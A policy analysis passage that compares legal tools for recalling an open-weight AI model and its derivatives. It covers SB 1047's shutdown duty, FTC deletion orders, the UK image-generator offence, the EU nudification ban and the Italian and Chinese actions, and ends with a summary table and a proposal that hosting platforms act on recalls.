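In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which addressed derivative models and shutdowns. It applied to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and cost over $100 million. Before it began training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

The bill counted unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and most fine-tunes as derivatives. A fine-tune became a new model, with its own responsible developer, only if it used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ calculations and cost over $10 million. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't cause catastrophic harm. For an original model just above the bill's threshold, that number of calculations is close to the Commission's limit of one third.

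But the shutdown covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. An early draft was broader, and was narrowed after open-source developers objected that nobody could shut down copies on other people's computers.

The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the company had to be able to cut off the resources the customer was using to train or run models. This could have stopped some large users of a dangerous model, even if the cloud company hadn't developed it. Small users would have been below the threshold.

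Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The Singapore model supports this objection. It was trained with about a ninth of the bill's minimum computing power, so the bill would not have covered it or any of its 5,000 derivatives.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies delete models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo app had used people's pictures to develop facial recognition without properly telling them. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures. It held the models and algorithms itself, so complying was fairly simple.

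A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system had wrongly flagged customers. The company had to delete the images, along with any models or algorithms built from them, and tell third parties to do the same. But the order bound only Rite Aid, so a third party that ignored the instruction would not have violated it.

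Rite Aid could identify the suppliers that had received its data, but the Singapore company would know only a few of the people who have its model. If it could identify the makers of 100 of the 5,000 derivatives, an order like the one against Rite Aid would result in 100 letters and have no effect on the other 4,900 derivatives.

The FTC would also need a legal basis for ordering a recall. Its deletion orders have mostly concerned data that a company collected or used unlawfully, but a dangerous model may have been trained on data that was lawfully collected and used. The agency could instead call the release an unfair practice, but it would have to show that the release was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid, and that its benefits didn't outweigh that injury.

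Recent decisions suggest that the agency would be reluctant to order a recall. In 2024 it barred a company called Rytr from selling an AI tool that could write fake product reviews. It cancelled the order in December 2025, reasoning that a tool isn't unlawful just because people could misuse it. The same reasoning would protect many open-weight models.

### Rules for holders

A government could also act against people who have copies of a model. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced by the government in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or file made or adapted to generate child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A later amendment allows approved organisations to test whether AI models can generate such images without breaking the law.

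This offence comes closer to a recall than anything the Commission can request, because a person with a copy on a laptop has to delete it or risk prison. It also doesn't depend on a licence or any contact with the developer. But of the 5,000 derivatives, it would cover only those that someone had adapted to make child abuse images. The original model can make many kinds of images, so possessing it wouldn't be a crime.

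The narrow definition makes the offence workable. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to keep a file made for this purpose, and those who do can get approval. Under a similar offence for the Singapore model, every company that uses it to answer emails would be committing a crime unless it deleted its copy in time. The government would need to set a deadline and publicise it widely. It would also have to decide whether someone who unknowingly holds a descendant under another name is guilty.

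The EU ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is aimed mainly at businesses. It covers AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The AI Act usually exempts open-source systems, but not from its list of prohibited practices, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by making such an app open source.

The Act's duties for users don't bind hobbyists, so if someone in Lyon runs a banned fine-tune at home, French prosecutors would have to use criminal law. A weights file without an app around it may also not count as an AI *system*, although a court could decide otherwise if the maker had clearly built it for the banned use.

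### Rules on access

In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. By then, DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

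The order affected only DeepSeek's hosted service. People in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and run them on their own machines. DeepSeek received no data when they did, so the authority's complaint no longer applied. A data-protection order therefore works against a hosted model but has almost no effect on open weights. It wouldn't affect the Singapore company unless the company also ran a chatbot.

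China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, China's internet regulator can have it blocked. The rules don't cover companies that use a model only internally.

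The Chinese authorities could therefore close public chatbots that run on the Singapore model or its derivatives, and block foreign ones. Cutting off access to the model files would be harder. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers get many of the same models from mirrors and Alibaba's ModelScope. The government could order Chinese sites to remove a model, and large companies would probably obey.

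### Who would have to act on the 5,000 derivatives

| Measure | Who would have to act | Effect on the derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| EU recall request | The Singapore company | None, unless others cooperate |
| US export controls | Nobody, while the weights count as published | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nobody, because the model is too small | None |
| FTC deletion order | The company, which must also notify recipients | Letters to the makers it can identify |
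| UK image-generator offence | Anyone in the UK with a prohibited file | Covers those adapted for child abuse images |
| EU nudification ban | Suppliers and professional users | Covers apps that make the banned images |
| Order like Italy's | The operator of a hosted service | None |
| Chinese rules | Operators of public services in mainland China | Covers those in public services |

Hugging Face hosts all 5,000 derivatives and could remove them faster than anyone else, but none of these measures clearly requires it to. The EU's Digital Services Act lets national authorities order a hosting site to act against specific illegal content. Such an order might work against a fine-tune made to undress people in photographs, but a fine-tune that answers questions about electricity bills doesn't obviously become illegal when the Commission asks its parent model's developer for a recall, because Article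 93 places the duty on the developer.

A legislature could fill this gap by requiring hosting platforms and large cloud companies to stop supplying or running a recalled model once a regulator notifies them. The law would have to define which derivatives it covers, set a standard of proof for lineage tests, and give uploaders a quick appeal. It would apply only to companies within the legislature's jurisdiction, but either the United States or the EU could probably bind Hugging Face, an American company with many European users.

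Such an order would immediately affect the roughly 2,070 adapters, even if the platform missed some of their pages, because new users would have to get the parent model from a private copy or a site that ignored the order.
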